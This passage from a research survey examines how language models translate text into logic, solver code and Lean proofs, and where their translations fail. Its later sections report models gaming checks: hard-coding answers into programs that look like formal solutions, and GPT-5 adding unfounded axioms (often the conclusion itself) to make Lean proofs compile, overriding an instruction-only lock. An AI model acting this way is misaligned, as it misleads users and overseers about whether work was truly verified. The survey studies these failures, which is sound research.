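Amonkar and colleagues examined how Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 failed on trip and meeting planning. Few programs crashed, and most crashes came from misuse of Z3's functions. The repair loop fixed most crashes and most cases in which the code found no plan. The failures that persisted were programs that ran but printed a wrong plan, which never triggered a repair.

A "no plan" message doesn't identify the faulty constraint, so a model could clear the message by loosening a constraint it had stated correctly. Overall accuracy still rose with the repair loop.

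To find the causes of the semantic errors, Amonkar and colleagues labelled 80 failures by hand, five for each combination of domain, code type and model (Qwen3 or GPT-5). They distinguished constraints that the program left out, constraints it stated wrongly, and faults in how it defined or called the solver. Wrongly stated constraints accounted for most of the failures overall and 95% of Qwen3's. In one case the model mistook a start time for an end time, and in another it wrote 9:16 where the problem required 9:18. Avoiding these reading and copying errors requires no difficult logic.

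The paper's introduction and conclusion list missing constraints first among the causes, but wrong constraints were much more common in the labels. The labels also can't be used to estimate how often models misstate a constraint, because the sample contains only failures, with the same number from easy and hard domains.

### Programs that only print an answer

Some programs did not translate the problem at all. Amonkar and colleagues labelled 160 of the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 produced before writing code. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and fewer than three-quarters of Qwen3's, were mainly about the code. In others, the model tried to solve the problem itself, by listing options and backtracking, before writing a program that did the same. These traces were on average more than 1.5 times as long as those about code.

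In the worst cases, the model worked out an answer and wrote it directly into the program, which had no constraints and did no search. One such program was for a 16-day trip with 7 days in Lyon, 7 in Bucharest and 4 in Porto. It prints an itinerary that was fixed before the program ran, though at a glance it looks like a formal statement of the problem because its first lines store these numbers and list the direct flights.

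Running a program like this doesn't check the answer, which is only as reliable as the model's unaided reasoning, yet a user might trust it more because it came out of a program. In the experiment, a correct answer of this kind still counts as a successful translation, so the scores for code overstate how often the models stated the problem properly.

The prompt may have encouraged the model to hard-code answers. It began with an instruction to solve the problem, and included another to work out a general solution method before writing any code. A prompt for only the constraints might have produced fewer hard-coded answers.

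### Where tools gave large gains

Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, found a large advantage for tools on a different kind of problem. Their 329 problems come from combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements. In one type, Golomb rulers, the model must place marks on a ruler so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The model must either supply an arrangement that works or say that none exists. A solver then checks the arrangement against the original constraints.

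Each of twelve models took the test twice, once without tools and once with the option of running Python for up to eight rounds. The Python environment included Z3 and similar solvers. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21.2 |
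| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 |

Pati and colleagues report an average gain of 28 points with tools. That figure matches the average for the six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that they treat as the frontier group. The average gain over all twelve models is about 20 points. On an easier set of problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with tools, falling from 82.7% to 71.8%.

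Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so much partly because it started so low. It ran without extended thinking, the setting that lets it reason at length before answering. Its unaided score of 18.5% is below the 30.7% that a program would score by always answering "no solution exists". The comparison therefore shows that running code can replace reasoning that the model was not allowed to do. GPT-5.5's 14-point gain is better evidence on whether code helps a model that reasons well.

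The way Pati and colleagues chose problems may also exaggerate the gains. They kept a problem only if at least one frontier model had failed it. This lowers the scores of the models used for selection, and if those models worked without tools during selection, it lowers their unaided scores most.

The models also did not always translate the problems into logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a brute-force loop, which tries one possibility after another, in 60% of its Python calls. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 54% of its calls, while Grok 4.20 used Z3 in 44%. Much of the benefit seems to come from fast computation in general, not only from solvers.

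Tools did not remove all the errors either. With Python, GPT-5.5 was right about whether a solution existed in 94.2% of problems, but gave a fully correct answer in only 80.9%. In about 13% of problems, it correctly said that an arrangement existed but submitted one that the checker rejected. A misstated constraint could cause this, but so could a formatting mistake or running out of rounds.

### Longer chains of deduction

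Wang, Seggoju and Paschke also found an advantage for the solver on longer deductions. They generated each problem by building a proof of a chosen length and having a language model turn its premises into English. The table compares accuracy at each length, again with a single attempt per problem.

| Steps of deduction | Reasoning in English | Translation and solver | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
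| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | +0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | +0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | +5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | +8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | +14.3 |

(The abstract's figures of 76.7% for the solver and 62.2% for English are ratios. They give accuracy on the longest problems as a share of accuracy on the shortest.)

The standard test sets stop at about five steps, which helps explain why the two methods look equal there. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unaided reasoning, mostly in open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Accuracy held steady over a range of difficulty and then dropped abruptly. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide the point at which a solver becomes worth using.

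The solver-aided score also fell by 22 points, although a longer proof doesn't make a solver's deductions less sound. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke attribute the fall to translation. The model had more predicates to keep consistent and more rules to apply to the right people and things.

The scores for each type of answer support this explanation. On the longest problems, the solver-aided system got 98% of the "uncertain" cases right, but only 58% of the true ones and 56% of the false ones. One broken step in a long proof would produce this pattern, because the solver returns "uncertain" when it can't complete a proof. Failed runs were probably rare, since the system then picked one of the three answers at random, and frequent guessing would have made it miss many more of the "uncertain" cases. Most of the wrong answers therefore seem to come from translations that ran without an error message.

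Distracting material made less difference than length. In problems with six to nine steps, adding copies of facts about other people had no clear effect on either method. Raising the share of rules that led to irrelevant conclusions from its lowest to its highest level reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 77.0% in English and from 86.7% to 83.7% with the solver.

Two features of the test affect the solver's measured advantage in opposite directions. The problems started out as logic, so their English sentences probably translate back into logic more easily than ordinary prose would. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke therefore call the measured advantage an upper bound. But they also discarded any problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which removed bad translations into English along with some problems that are simply hard for unaided models.

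### Why the results differ

The comparisons differ most in how much of the difficulty lies in the text. A scheduling problem contains many facts, such as times, places and travel distances, and the model has to copy each one correctly. A Golomb ruler takes one sentence to describe and a few lines to encode, but finding one can require an enormous search. Translation helps most when a short description leads to a long computation. The long deductions fall in between, since both the text and the reasoning grow.

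The studies also differed in how much freedom they gave the models. Pati and colleagues let them decide whether to use code, look at the output and try again, and most successful runs used this freedom. When they replayed the logs and cut each run off after four rounds instead of eight, some models lost up to 37 points. In the scheduling study, a model had to write code even if it could have answered directly, and it saw a result only when something had visibly failed. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke allowed no second attempt, so their results may understate what a practical solver-aided system can do.

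### Errors in the reasoning around a tool

All these comparisons score the final answer, which can be right even when the argument for it is poor. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examined the arguments themselves. They collected competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and gave 1,000 of them to seven models, with and without a code interpreter.

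With a code interpreter, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini improved by 19 points. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then compared the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. Arithmetic and algebra errors were less common with the interpreter. But logical errors, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable solution strategies were more common in nearly all cases, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

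In one example, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs, where the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a script that searched up to a limit and found three sets, including 6 to 11, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". The script worked and the answer is right, but a finite search can't show that no larger set exists, and the model gave no proof for numbers beyond the limit.

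This is a different fault from mistranslation. The tool correctly answered the question it received, and the model claimed more than the result supported.

The evidence for the shift in errors is weaker than the accuracy figures because GPT-5 rated the errors and was also one of the seven models tested. Its choices between solutions to the same problem were also mixed. It chose the solution written without code 52.4% of the time on average, but more often chose the version with code for Claude Opus 4 and, by a narrow margin, for o4-mini, the two models that had gained the most accuracy from the interpreter.

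Fatahi Bayat and colleagues manually checked ten solutions per model that their automatic measures had marked as suspicious, and found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54% of them. Because they chose the most suspicious cases, the rate among all solutions is probably much lower.

They also told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary tool-aided ones 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored without a tool.

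## Studies that read and label the wrong formulas

Several research groups have read through the formulas themselves and sorted the mistakes by kind, because a low score alone doesn't show whether a system reversed a rule or left out a premise.

### Kinds of semantic error

Each wrong formula in this table would run without an error message.

| Error | Sentence | Faithful formula | Wrong formula |
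|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | "Every cat swims." | ∀x (Cat(x) → Swims(x)) | ∀x (Swims(x) → Cat(x)) |
| Wrong quantifier | "Some cats swim." | ∃x (Cat(x) ∧ Swims(x)) | ∀x (Cat(x) → Swims(x)) |
| Wrong scope | "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee." | ¬Student(alice) ∧ ¬LikesCoffee(alice) | ¬(Student(alice) ∧ LikesCoffee(alice)) |
| Lost negation | "No integer is fruity." | ∀x (Integer(x) → ¬Fruity(x)) | ∀x (Integer(x) → Fruity(x)) |
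| Inclusive for exclusive "or" | "James either takes the course or has a job." | (Course(james) ∨ Job(james)) ∧ ¬(Course(james) ∧ Job(james)) | Course(james) ∨ Job(james) |
| One concept under two names | "Wren is a cat. Cats swim." | Cat(wren); ∀x (Cat(x) → Swims(x)) | Cat(wren); ∀x (Cats(x) → Swims(x)) |
| Omitted premise | "Wren is a cat. Cats swim." | Cat(wren); ∀x (Cat(x) → Swims(x)) | Cat(wren) |

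Reversing a rule or losing a negation adds a claim that isn't in the text, so the solver may prove something false. Leaving out a premise or splitting a name only removes information, so an answer that should be "true" or "false" can come back as "unknown". The wrong formulas about Alice and James are also weaker than the faithful ones, so using them as premises has the same effect.

The sentence about James is shortened from an example in *LOGICPO* (Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya, 2025). Its row is the most debatable, because "either … or" usually, but not always, means that both options can't be true at once.

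### Finding errors with a grammar

McGinness and Baumgartner ran their tests in December 2023 on models that are now obsolete, but their method is still one of the clearest ways to label translation errors. They divided semantic errors into shallow and deep ones. A reader can confidently correct a shallow error, such as "Cats" for "Cat", without seeing the original English, but needs the English to correct a deep error, such as a reversed implication.

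The models translated PrOntoQA problems into logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules. An algorithm called SEDAC (Semantic Error Detection and Correction) then compared each program with the English problem:

1. A script repairs simple syntax errors. SEDAC ignores any line that it still can't parse.
2. The hand-written grammar translates the English into a set of reference formulas, N.
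3. For each formula f in the model's program, a theorem prover tests whether N entails f. If it does, f passes.
4. If f fails, SEDAC proposes altered versions. Some alterations tidy up names, for example by turning plurals into singulars. Others reverse the implication, or add or remove a negation in its conclusion.
5. The prover tests the altered versions, and SEDAC keeps those that N entails.
6. If several remain, SEDAC picks the one that lets the corrected program entail the most formulas in N. If none remains, it records f as an error that it can't fix.

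In one example, the English premises are that no integer is fruity and that Wren is an integer. The model translates the first premise into a rule that everything fruity is an integer, which the English doesn't entail. SEDAC negates the rule's conclusion, so the rule becomes that nothing fruity is an integer. This is equivalent to the first premise, and the program can now prove that Wren is not fruity.

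The next table shows the results when the prompt included one worked example. All figures are averages per 100 problems, and one problem can contain both kinds of error.

| Model | Shallow errors | Deep errors | Wrong answers before repair | After syntax repair | After shallow repair | After full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 24 | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 6 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
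| Gemini-Pro | 16.7 | 27.7 | 33 | 26 | 23 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini made more deep errors than shallow ones, although the paper's text describes shallow errors as the most common type for all three models. Shallow repair reduced Gemini's wrong answers by only about 30%. The paper gives the reduction as 45–72%, which fits only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

SEDAC tests entailment in one direction only, so it misses some errors. If a premise is omitted, there is no formula to test. An inclusive "or" would pass even where the text means "one or the other but not both", because that entails "at least one". McGinness and Baumgartner chose the one-way test deliberately, since a program may lack some premises and still answer the question correctly.

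An omission does more harm under the closed-world assumption, where failing to prove that Tom is a cat counts as proof that he isn't. McGinness and Baumgartner tested this by rerunning the repaired programs with and without this assumption. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were correct, was 98% with open-world reasoning and 81% with closed-world reasoning.

They also ran SEDAC only on the 440 problems that the systems answered wrongly. The error counts leave out wrong formulas that still produced right answers, though the researchers could have used the algorithm to look for those too.

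### Why the method needs artificial English

SEDAC can fix a translation only after the grammar has produced a correct one. To write the grammar, McGinness and Baumgartner worked out the sentence patterns from PrOntoQA examples and took the vocabulary from the source code that generates them. Their grammar turns "Cats swim" and "Every cat swims" into the same formula, but they warn that even small departures from the expected patterns would break it.

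The logic is also unusually easy. Each problem produces at most 20 formulas, all of a restricted kind for which a prover can always determine whether one set entails another. Each test took less than a second. Ordinary prose can require formulas on which a prover never finishes, and it relies on background knowledge that no grammar would supply.

On PrOntoQA, the grammar and a prover could answer every question without a language model, so the scores after full repair don't indicate what a practical system could achieve. They do show that nearly all the wrong answers came from errors that SEDAC could find and undo, which is good evidence that translation was at fault. Shallow repair doesn't need the grammar, so it could work on other texts, but it didn't correct most of Gemini's wrong answers. The section on faithfulness checks covers later work that uses grammars to certify translations.

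### Reading failures by hand

For natural text, someone has to read the formulas. Olausson and colleagues did this for LINC on FOLIO and found three kinds of failure:

- The formulas lacked information that the text left unstated.
- The formulas lost information that the text did state, because of how the model chose to represent it.
- The formulas contained syntax errors.

The second kind can be hard to spot. For example, a model that writes FliesFromLGA(john) puts the airport in the predicate's name, where the solver can't use it.

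Step-by-step reasoning in English failed in other ways. The model sometimes gave an answer that contradicted its own reasoning, made an invalid deduction, or failed to find a long chain of steps. With GPT-4, LINC was more often correct than English reasoning when it answered "true" or "false", but it missed more of the problems where one of those was the right answer. This pattern is consistent with information being lost in translation. The two methods tended to fail on different problems.

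Vishwanadha and colleagues later labelled the wrong responses of four systems by hand, using the same three categories. Two of the systems were small models that they had fine-tuned on translations of FOLIO problems.

| System | Unstated information missing | Stated information lost | Syntax error | Other wrong translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM with GPT-3.5 | 18 | 20 | 84 | 4 |
| LINC with GPT-3.5 | 22 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
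| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 10 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, fine-tuned | 13 | 20 | 14 | 1 |

The fine-tuned models had 14 syntax errors each, against 36 for LINC. But the totals for the other three columns, which count non-syntax failures, were similar, at 36 for LINC and 34 for each fine-tuned model. This may be partly because fine-tuning taught the models to write syntactically valid formulas without making them better at capturing what the sentences mean. Vishwanadha and colleagues suggest that their models lost stated information by packing too much into long predicates. The comparison with LINC is rough because the underlying models differ as well as the training.

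### SymbCoT's failures

SymbCoT, a system from 2024, translates a problem into logic but then has the language model, rather than a solver, reason over the formulas, so a wrong answer can come from either step. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, examined SymbCoT's failures on FOLIO and AR-LSAT and call translation errors "a major source" of failure on both. They don't explain how they decided which step caused each failure, so the attribution is hard to check. (This paper is separate from the rewording study, which is by an overlapping group.)

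In the same paper, Li and colleagues report GPT-4's "translation accuracy" as 91% on PrOntoQA, 74% on FOLIO and 43% on AR-LSAT. They got these figures by passing the translations to a solver and scoring its answers. The figures are identical to the paper's final scores for Logic-LM. Like any score based on a solver's answers, they measure more than translation.

Their own system provides more direct evidence. It translates a sentence only when it is confident in the result and leaves the rest in English (21% of the text on FOLIO and 37% on AR-LSAT). It scored 4.7 points higher on average than a version that translated everything. Translating every sentence therefore seems to have done some harm, although full translation worked slightly better on PrOntoQA.

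### A prover and a model judge: the 771 wrong parses

Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, automated both the search for errors and the labelling. Their sentences came from SICK, a collection of pairs of simple English sentences. An older rule-based system parsed each sentence and built a reference formula for it. Funakura and colleagues kept a pair only if a prover, given the two formulas, confirmed the human judgement that one sentence entailed or contradicted the other.

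They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on these formulas and tested it on 2,580 more. A prediction counted as correct if a prover could show that it and the reference formula entailed each other. By this test, 69% of predictions were correct, although over 99% were well formed. T5-Base scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of how many parts two formulas share, so formulas with most parts in common often differ in meaning.

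GPT-5, with five examples in its prompt and minimal reasoning, passed 51% of the time. Some of its failures were probably differences in convention, because the reference formulas give every action its own variable, an unusual notation that GPT-5 had to learn from the examples.

In its best run, T5-Base produced 771 formulas that were well formed but not equivalent to the reference. GPT-4o labelled each one with its most serious problem, chosen from a list of eleven. It labelled 48.9% as quantifier-count mismatches, where the formula introduced more or fewer variables than the reference, and another 32.9% as having the wrong predicate name.

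An extra variable changed the meaning of T5-Base's formula for "A man is riding a mechanical bull." In the reference formula, the man rides something that is both a bull and mechanical. T5-Base used separate variables for the two properties, so in its formula the man rides a bull and something, not necessarily the bull, is mechanical.

Funakura and colleagues regard both kinds of error as misreadings of the sentence, but the naming errors are less clearly misreadings. One of their examples is "loud" in place of "loudly". The resulting formula isn't equivalent to the reference, but the change would do no harm in a longer problem if the model used the same name throughout. The experiment tested sentences one at a time, so it couldn't show whether the model used names consistently.

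The reference formulas can be wrong as well. For "Three boys are jumping in the leaves", the reference introduces one object and describes it as both "boy" and "three". A model that correctly introduced three different boys would fail the test and probably receive the quantifier-count label.

### What the 2026 analyses count

Two papers from 2026 examine translation by smaller models, and both give fuller counts of syntactic errors than of semantic ones.

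The first study, *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026), has the model identify only the outermost structure of a sentence, such as an "and" or an "every". The system then feeds the parts back to the model until nothing is left to break down, and an ordinary program assembles the formula. When Putra and colleagues put this translator into Logic-LM, 99% of its translations ran with all thirteen models they tested. But on FOLIO, the translations that ran led to the right answer between 26% and 41% of the time, while guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

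Putra and colleagues count the incomplete and invalid pieces of output for each model, but describe two common semantic errors only through examples. One is the wrong scope in the sentence about Alice. The other involves words with a hidden negation, such as "unable". The translator analysed "John is unable to walk" as "not" plus "John is not unable to walk", then analysed that as "not" plus the original sentence, and so looped between the two sentences.

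Neither error seems frequent enough to explain such low scores on FOLIO. A more likely cause, which the paper mentions separately, is that the system translates each sentence on its own, so it can produce unrelated predicates for "father" and "parent". On ProofWriter, where sentences repeat the same words, the same translator reached 91% with the best model.

The second paper, *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026), sorts errors by the messages that Prover9 returns. The categories include unmatched parentheses, missing quantifiers, unknown symbols, and predicates that appear with different numbers of arguments. It has no categories for semantic errors, which Prover9 can't detect, and uses final accuracy as a substitute.

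That leaves a large share of the failures unclassified. For four fine-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 55–70% of the FOLIO translations ran, and 31–41% of all problems were answered correctly. These rates imply that 34–45% of the translations that ran led to a wrong answer, depending on the model.

Some errors in the syntactic categories are mistakes in meaning that happened to trigger an error message. In one example, a model wrote Sees(tiger, mouse) in one formula and Sees(mouse) in another, leaving out who saw the mouse. Prover9 reported an error because the predicate had two arguments in one formula and one in the other. If the model had left out the subject both times, Prover9 would have accepted the formulas.

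Thatikonda and colleagues also check whether a model uses the predicates it planned to use. The model lists its predicates before writing the formulas, and a score called coverage gives the share of predicates in the formulas that were on the list. Coverage can reveal a predicate whose name changes between the list and the formulas, but a model can score 100% with a list that misrepresents the text.

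### How far to trust the labels

Funakura and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o's labels. Vishwanadha and colleagues labelled by hand but don't report how often two people agreed. The breakdowns therefore give a rough idea of which errors are common, and small differences between categories may be due to who or what did the labelling.

People can also misread formulas. A conditional in one FOLIO problem is that if Rock is neither a fly nor a bird, he neither flies nor breathes. The fine-tuned models negated the whole conditional. Their formula means that Rock is a fly or a bird, and that he flies or breathes. Vishwanadha and colleagues write that LINC produced the correct formula. But as printed, LINC's formula uses Fly(Rock) both for being a fly and for flying, so it doesn't match the sentence either.

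*NL2Logic* has a similar error in the example that explains its method. In the sentence, Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who is aware of it. In the printed formula, she is either a student who is aware of it or a non-student who is unaware. The error involves "unaware", the kind of word that the paper later identifies as a source of translation errors.

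A reader who assumes the dataset's label is correct can also look for a translation error that isn't there, as in the Marvin example. Vishwanadha and colleagues found four cases in which a model's formula fitted the English better than FOLIO's reference formula did.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

Most of these studies read only failures. Amonkar and colleagues, for example, labelled 80 failed constraint programs. Vishwanadha and colleagues also read 117 translations that had led to the correct answer, "true", and found an either-or mistake in 13 of them (11%). The mistake appeared in 6 of 48 and 5 of 35 translations from two versions of Phi-3.5 Mini, and in 2 of 34 from LINC with GPT-3.5.

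The sentence about James shows why such a mistake can go unnoticed. If another premise is that he isn't taking the course, he must have a job, whether "or" is inclusive or exclusive. But if the premise is that he is taking the course, the exclusive reading implies that he has no job, while the inclusive one leaves the question open. The mistaken formula therefore leads to the right answer in the first case and a wrong one in the second.

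Since an inclusive reading of "either … or" is sometimes reasonable, a strict reader might not count all 13 as errors. The paper contains a clearer case, which its authors present as an example of a good translation. The problem says that the SAT, an American college entrance test, was originally not aligned with school curricula, and that the version introduced in 2016 reflects more closely what students learn. The question is whether the SAT has been better aligned since 2016, and the label is "true". These are the formulas that matter:

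- ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ ¬Aligned(x))
- ∀x ((SAT(x) ∧ IntroducedIn2016(x)) → Aligned(x))
- Question: ∀x (IntroducedIn2016(x) → Aligned(x))

Under the first formula, everything is an SAT and nothing is aligned. The second formula therefore applies to everything, and the statement in question follows. This proof works only because the model mistakenly wrote ∧ instead of → in the first formula. With →, it would have failed, since something other than an SAT might have been introduced in 2016. Prover9 would have returned "uncertain", and the system would have been marked wrong.

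Vishwanadha and colleagues kept translations whose answer matched the label, so this incorrect translation was included in their training data. They acknowledge this weakness.

The problem is probably worse when the right answer is "uncertain", because almost any loss of information in translation can produce that answer. That label applies to 33% of the original FOLIO training problems, but to 52% of the translations that Vishwanadha and colleagues kept for the first stage of training. Some of those problems may be easier to translate, but broken translations that ended in "uncertain" by default would also have passed the filter. The hand check covered only answers of "true", so the 11% doesn't include any of these broken translations.

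## Experiments in which the model writes both the axioms and the proof

The model had finished translating before the prover began, so its mistaken formula about the SAT made a proof possible by accident. A model that also writes the proof can detect where the proof gets stuck and could change the axioms to get past that point.

In the proof assistant Lean, one line is enough to do this. A line that starts with `axiom` introduces a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Here is the earlier voting problem with one axiom too many:

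```
axiom Person : Type
axiom Ben : Person
axiom Member : Person → Prop
axiom Vote : Person → Prop
axiom h1 : ∀ x : Person, Vote x → Member x
axiom h2 : Member Ben
axiom h3 : Vote Ben
theorem goal : Vote Ben := h3
```

The correct answer is still "unknown", but Lean accepts the file because `goal` follows from `h3`. A fabricated axiom is an assumption, like `h3`, that has no basis in the source text.

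Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested models for "formalization gaming", their term for translation errors that let a proof compile when a faithful translation would not have. The definition depends on the error's effect, not on intention, so it also covers an innocent misreading that happens to let the proof compile.

### Asking for a proof of the claim and of its negation

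Kim and colleagues gave 303 problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025. Of these problems, 203 came from FOLIO's validation set and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no questions that take three to five steps of reasoning. Each model had to declare its own predicates, write the premises as axioms, state the conclusion as a theorem and try to prove it or its negation. If Lean reported an error, the model could revise its code, with up to three attempts in all.

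In one-pass generation, the model wrote all of this in a single response. Kim and colleagues compared three versions of the task, running each one three times:

- Baseline: the model decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.
- Directed: the model gets each problem twice, once with instructions to prove the claim and once with instructions to prove its negation. It may report failure, and the prompt includes an example of this.
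- Nudged: the task is the same, but the prompt adds a hint that a literal translation may not be sufficient, and it gives no example of failure.

Asking the model to prove a claim and, in a separate run, its negation can catch a model that adjusts its axioms to suit the request. No consistent set of axioms can prove both, so if both runs succeed, either the model formalized the problem differently in the two runs or the premises contradict each other. The test can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. For example, a model that wrongly writes "all members vote" in both runs will prove that Ben votes and fail to prove that he doesn't, so its results will look consistent.

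Between 87% and 99% of the one-pass outputs compiled, but an output can compile without containing a proof. For instance, the baseline prompt's example of an "uncertain" answer is a list of axioms followed by a comment that no proof is possible.

The models' rates of giving up are more informative. The next table compares these rates on FOLIO with the rates that would result if every answer matched its label.

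| Task | GPT-5 gave up | DeepSeek-R1 gave up | Rate implied by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer | 43.1% | 42.9% | 34.0% |
| Prove the claim | 65.7% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Prove the negation | 72.2% | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| Prove the claim, with the hint | 61.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| Prove the negation, with the hint | 67.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |

Without the hint, both models gave up about as often as the labels implied they should, or more often. The hint lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points, to slightly below the rate implied by the labels. In the baseline, 94–98% of the "true" and "false" answers matched the label. These figures support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that there was no systematic gaming in one-pass generation.

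Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. Eight FOLIO problems were defective, and excluding them left only four cases, all from GPT-5 with the hint.

On Multi-LogiEval, both proofs succeeded for 3 to 11 problems, partly because some questions are ambiguous. One such question is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises imply that Alex did not get sunburnt. If the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, it was sunny", the answer is yes, because an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. If it means "Alex got sunburnt and it was sunny", the answer is no. A model can therefore prove both answers without misrepresenting any premise.

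### Wrong answers from faithful translations

Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 124 one-pass runs that ended in a proof of the wrong answer, and it rated the translation faithful in 95 of them (77%). Their error counts add up to 290 over all the runs. They don't explain the difference, but the 124 probably counts repeated errors on the same problem once.

If the judge was right, mistranslation did not cause those 95 errors. Faulty deduction is also unlikely, because Lean checked the proofs. The cause must then be a wrong label, premises that contradict each other, or a sentence that the annotators read differently. But the judge may also have missed translation errors.

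Of the 29 translations judged unfaithful, 11 added a piece of common knowledge, which was the most common fault. Only two assumed the conclusion outright. The share of unfaithful translations was 35% with the hint (17 cases) and 16% in the other two conditions combined (12 cases). The hint may have had some effect, but these numbers are small.

The eight defective FOLIO problems come from three stories:

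- In three problems, working in student jobs implies needing to earn money. A later premise is that Hannah works in student jobs and that, if she needs to earn money, she doesn't need to. She therefore both needs to and doesn't.
- In four problems, one premise is that James works in the lab and the next is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job.
- In one problem, a premise places Beijing in northern China, and the question is whether it is in southern China. The label is "uncertain", and Kim and colleagues argue that it should be "false".

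Each of the first seven problems has contradictory premises, which entail everything, so a model could prove both answers even with a perfect translation. The Beijing problem is less clear-cut. A solver treats "northern" and "southern" as unrelated predicates, so "false" follows only if a premise rules out being in both.

A fuller audit suggests that many more FOLIO entries are faulty. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked the same validation set. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%); 88 had semantic errors and 29 had syntactic ones. The rate is high partly because an entry can be a whole story, averaging about six sentences, and one bad formula makes the entry wrong. Most of the 22 problems that Olausson and colleagues had rejected in an earlier version had faults that a script could detect.

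Brunello and colleagues also corrected 17 of the 202 labels. GPT-5's baseline runs on FOLIO averaged seven wrong "true" or "false" answers each. Faulty labels could account for many of these, but neither group reports comparing the wrong answers with the corrected labels.

Faulty reference formulas also affect studies that use them to score translations. When Brunello and colleagues switched to the corrected formulas, the scores of three models rose by 11 to 23 points. The models also received a corrected list of predicates to translate into, which may explain part of the rise.

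*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a cleaned version of FOLIO for which language models revised the formulas until the prover's verdict matched the expected label. If a label is wrong, this procedure will replace correct formulas with incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues were looking for much the same fault.

### Separating translation from proof

One possible safeguard is to settle the translation before the proof begins. In the two-stage version of the experiment, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. In a separate call, it received this code and the original English and had to replace the placeholder with a proof.

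Kim and colleagues describe the first-stage code as locked, but the lock was only an instruction in the prompt. The model had to return the complete file, so it could still change the axioms. The researchers detected changes afterwards by comparing the two versions.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases, about 12% of its runs. After excluding two that involved defective problems, Kim and colleagues had the judge classify the remaining 105:

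- 59 assumed the conclusion itself.
- 17 added common knowledge that the premises don't mention.
- 13 added something invented.
- 12 introduced a contradiction.
- 2 contained a mistranslation.
- 2 were faithful.

When the model assumes the conclusion in its axioms, the tool's check adds no evidence for what the model already claimed, as with the hard-coded answers in the scheduling study.

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms after failed attempts at a proof. It added them on 88 problems, and on 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others. On those 73 problems, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without.

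The design of the second stage probably encouraged this. Its prompt asked for a valid proof and showed only a successful example, but about a third of the FOLIO problems are labelled "uncertain", meaning no proof should exist. On those problems, GPT-5 gave 90 wrong "true" or "false" answers over three runs, compared with 13 in the baseline. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model couldn't return to the first stage to correct its translation, which may have led it to make unfaithful changes. The 107 cases are therefore weak evidence about how often GPT-5 would add axioms if it were allowed to give up.

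DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two cases, but its accuracy on FOLIO also fell, from 87% to 76%. Kim and colleagues trace its wrong answers to axioms it mistranslated in the first stage. Comparing the axioms across stages can't reveal these errors, because the second stage keeps the same axioms.

Separating the stages also made the results less stable. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 94% of the FOLIO problems in the baseline, but for only 72% in the two-stage version. Some premises changed meaning between runs. For example, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everybody in another.

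### Case 177

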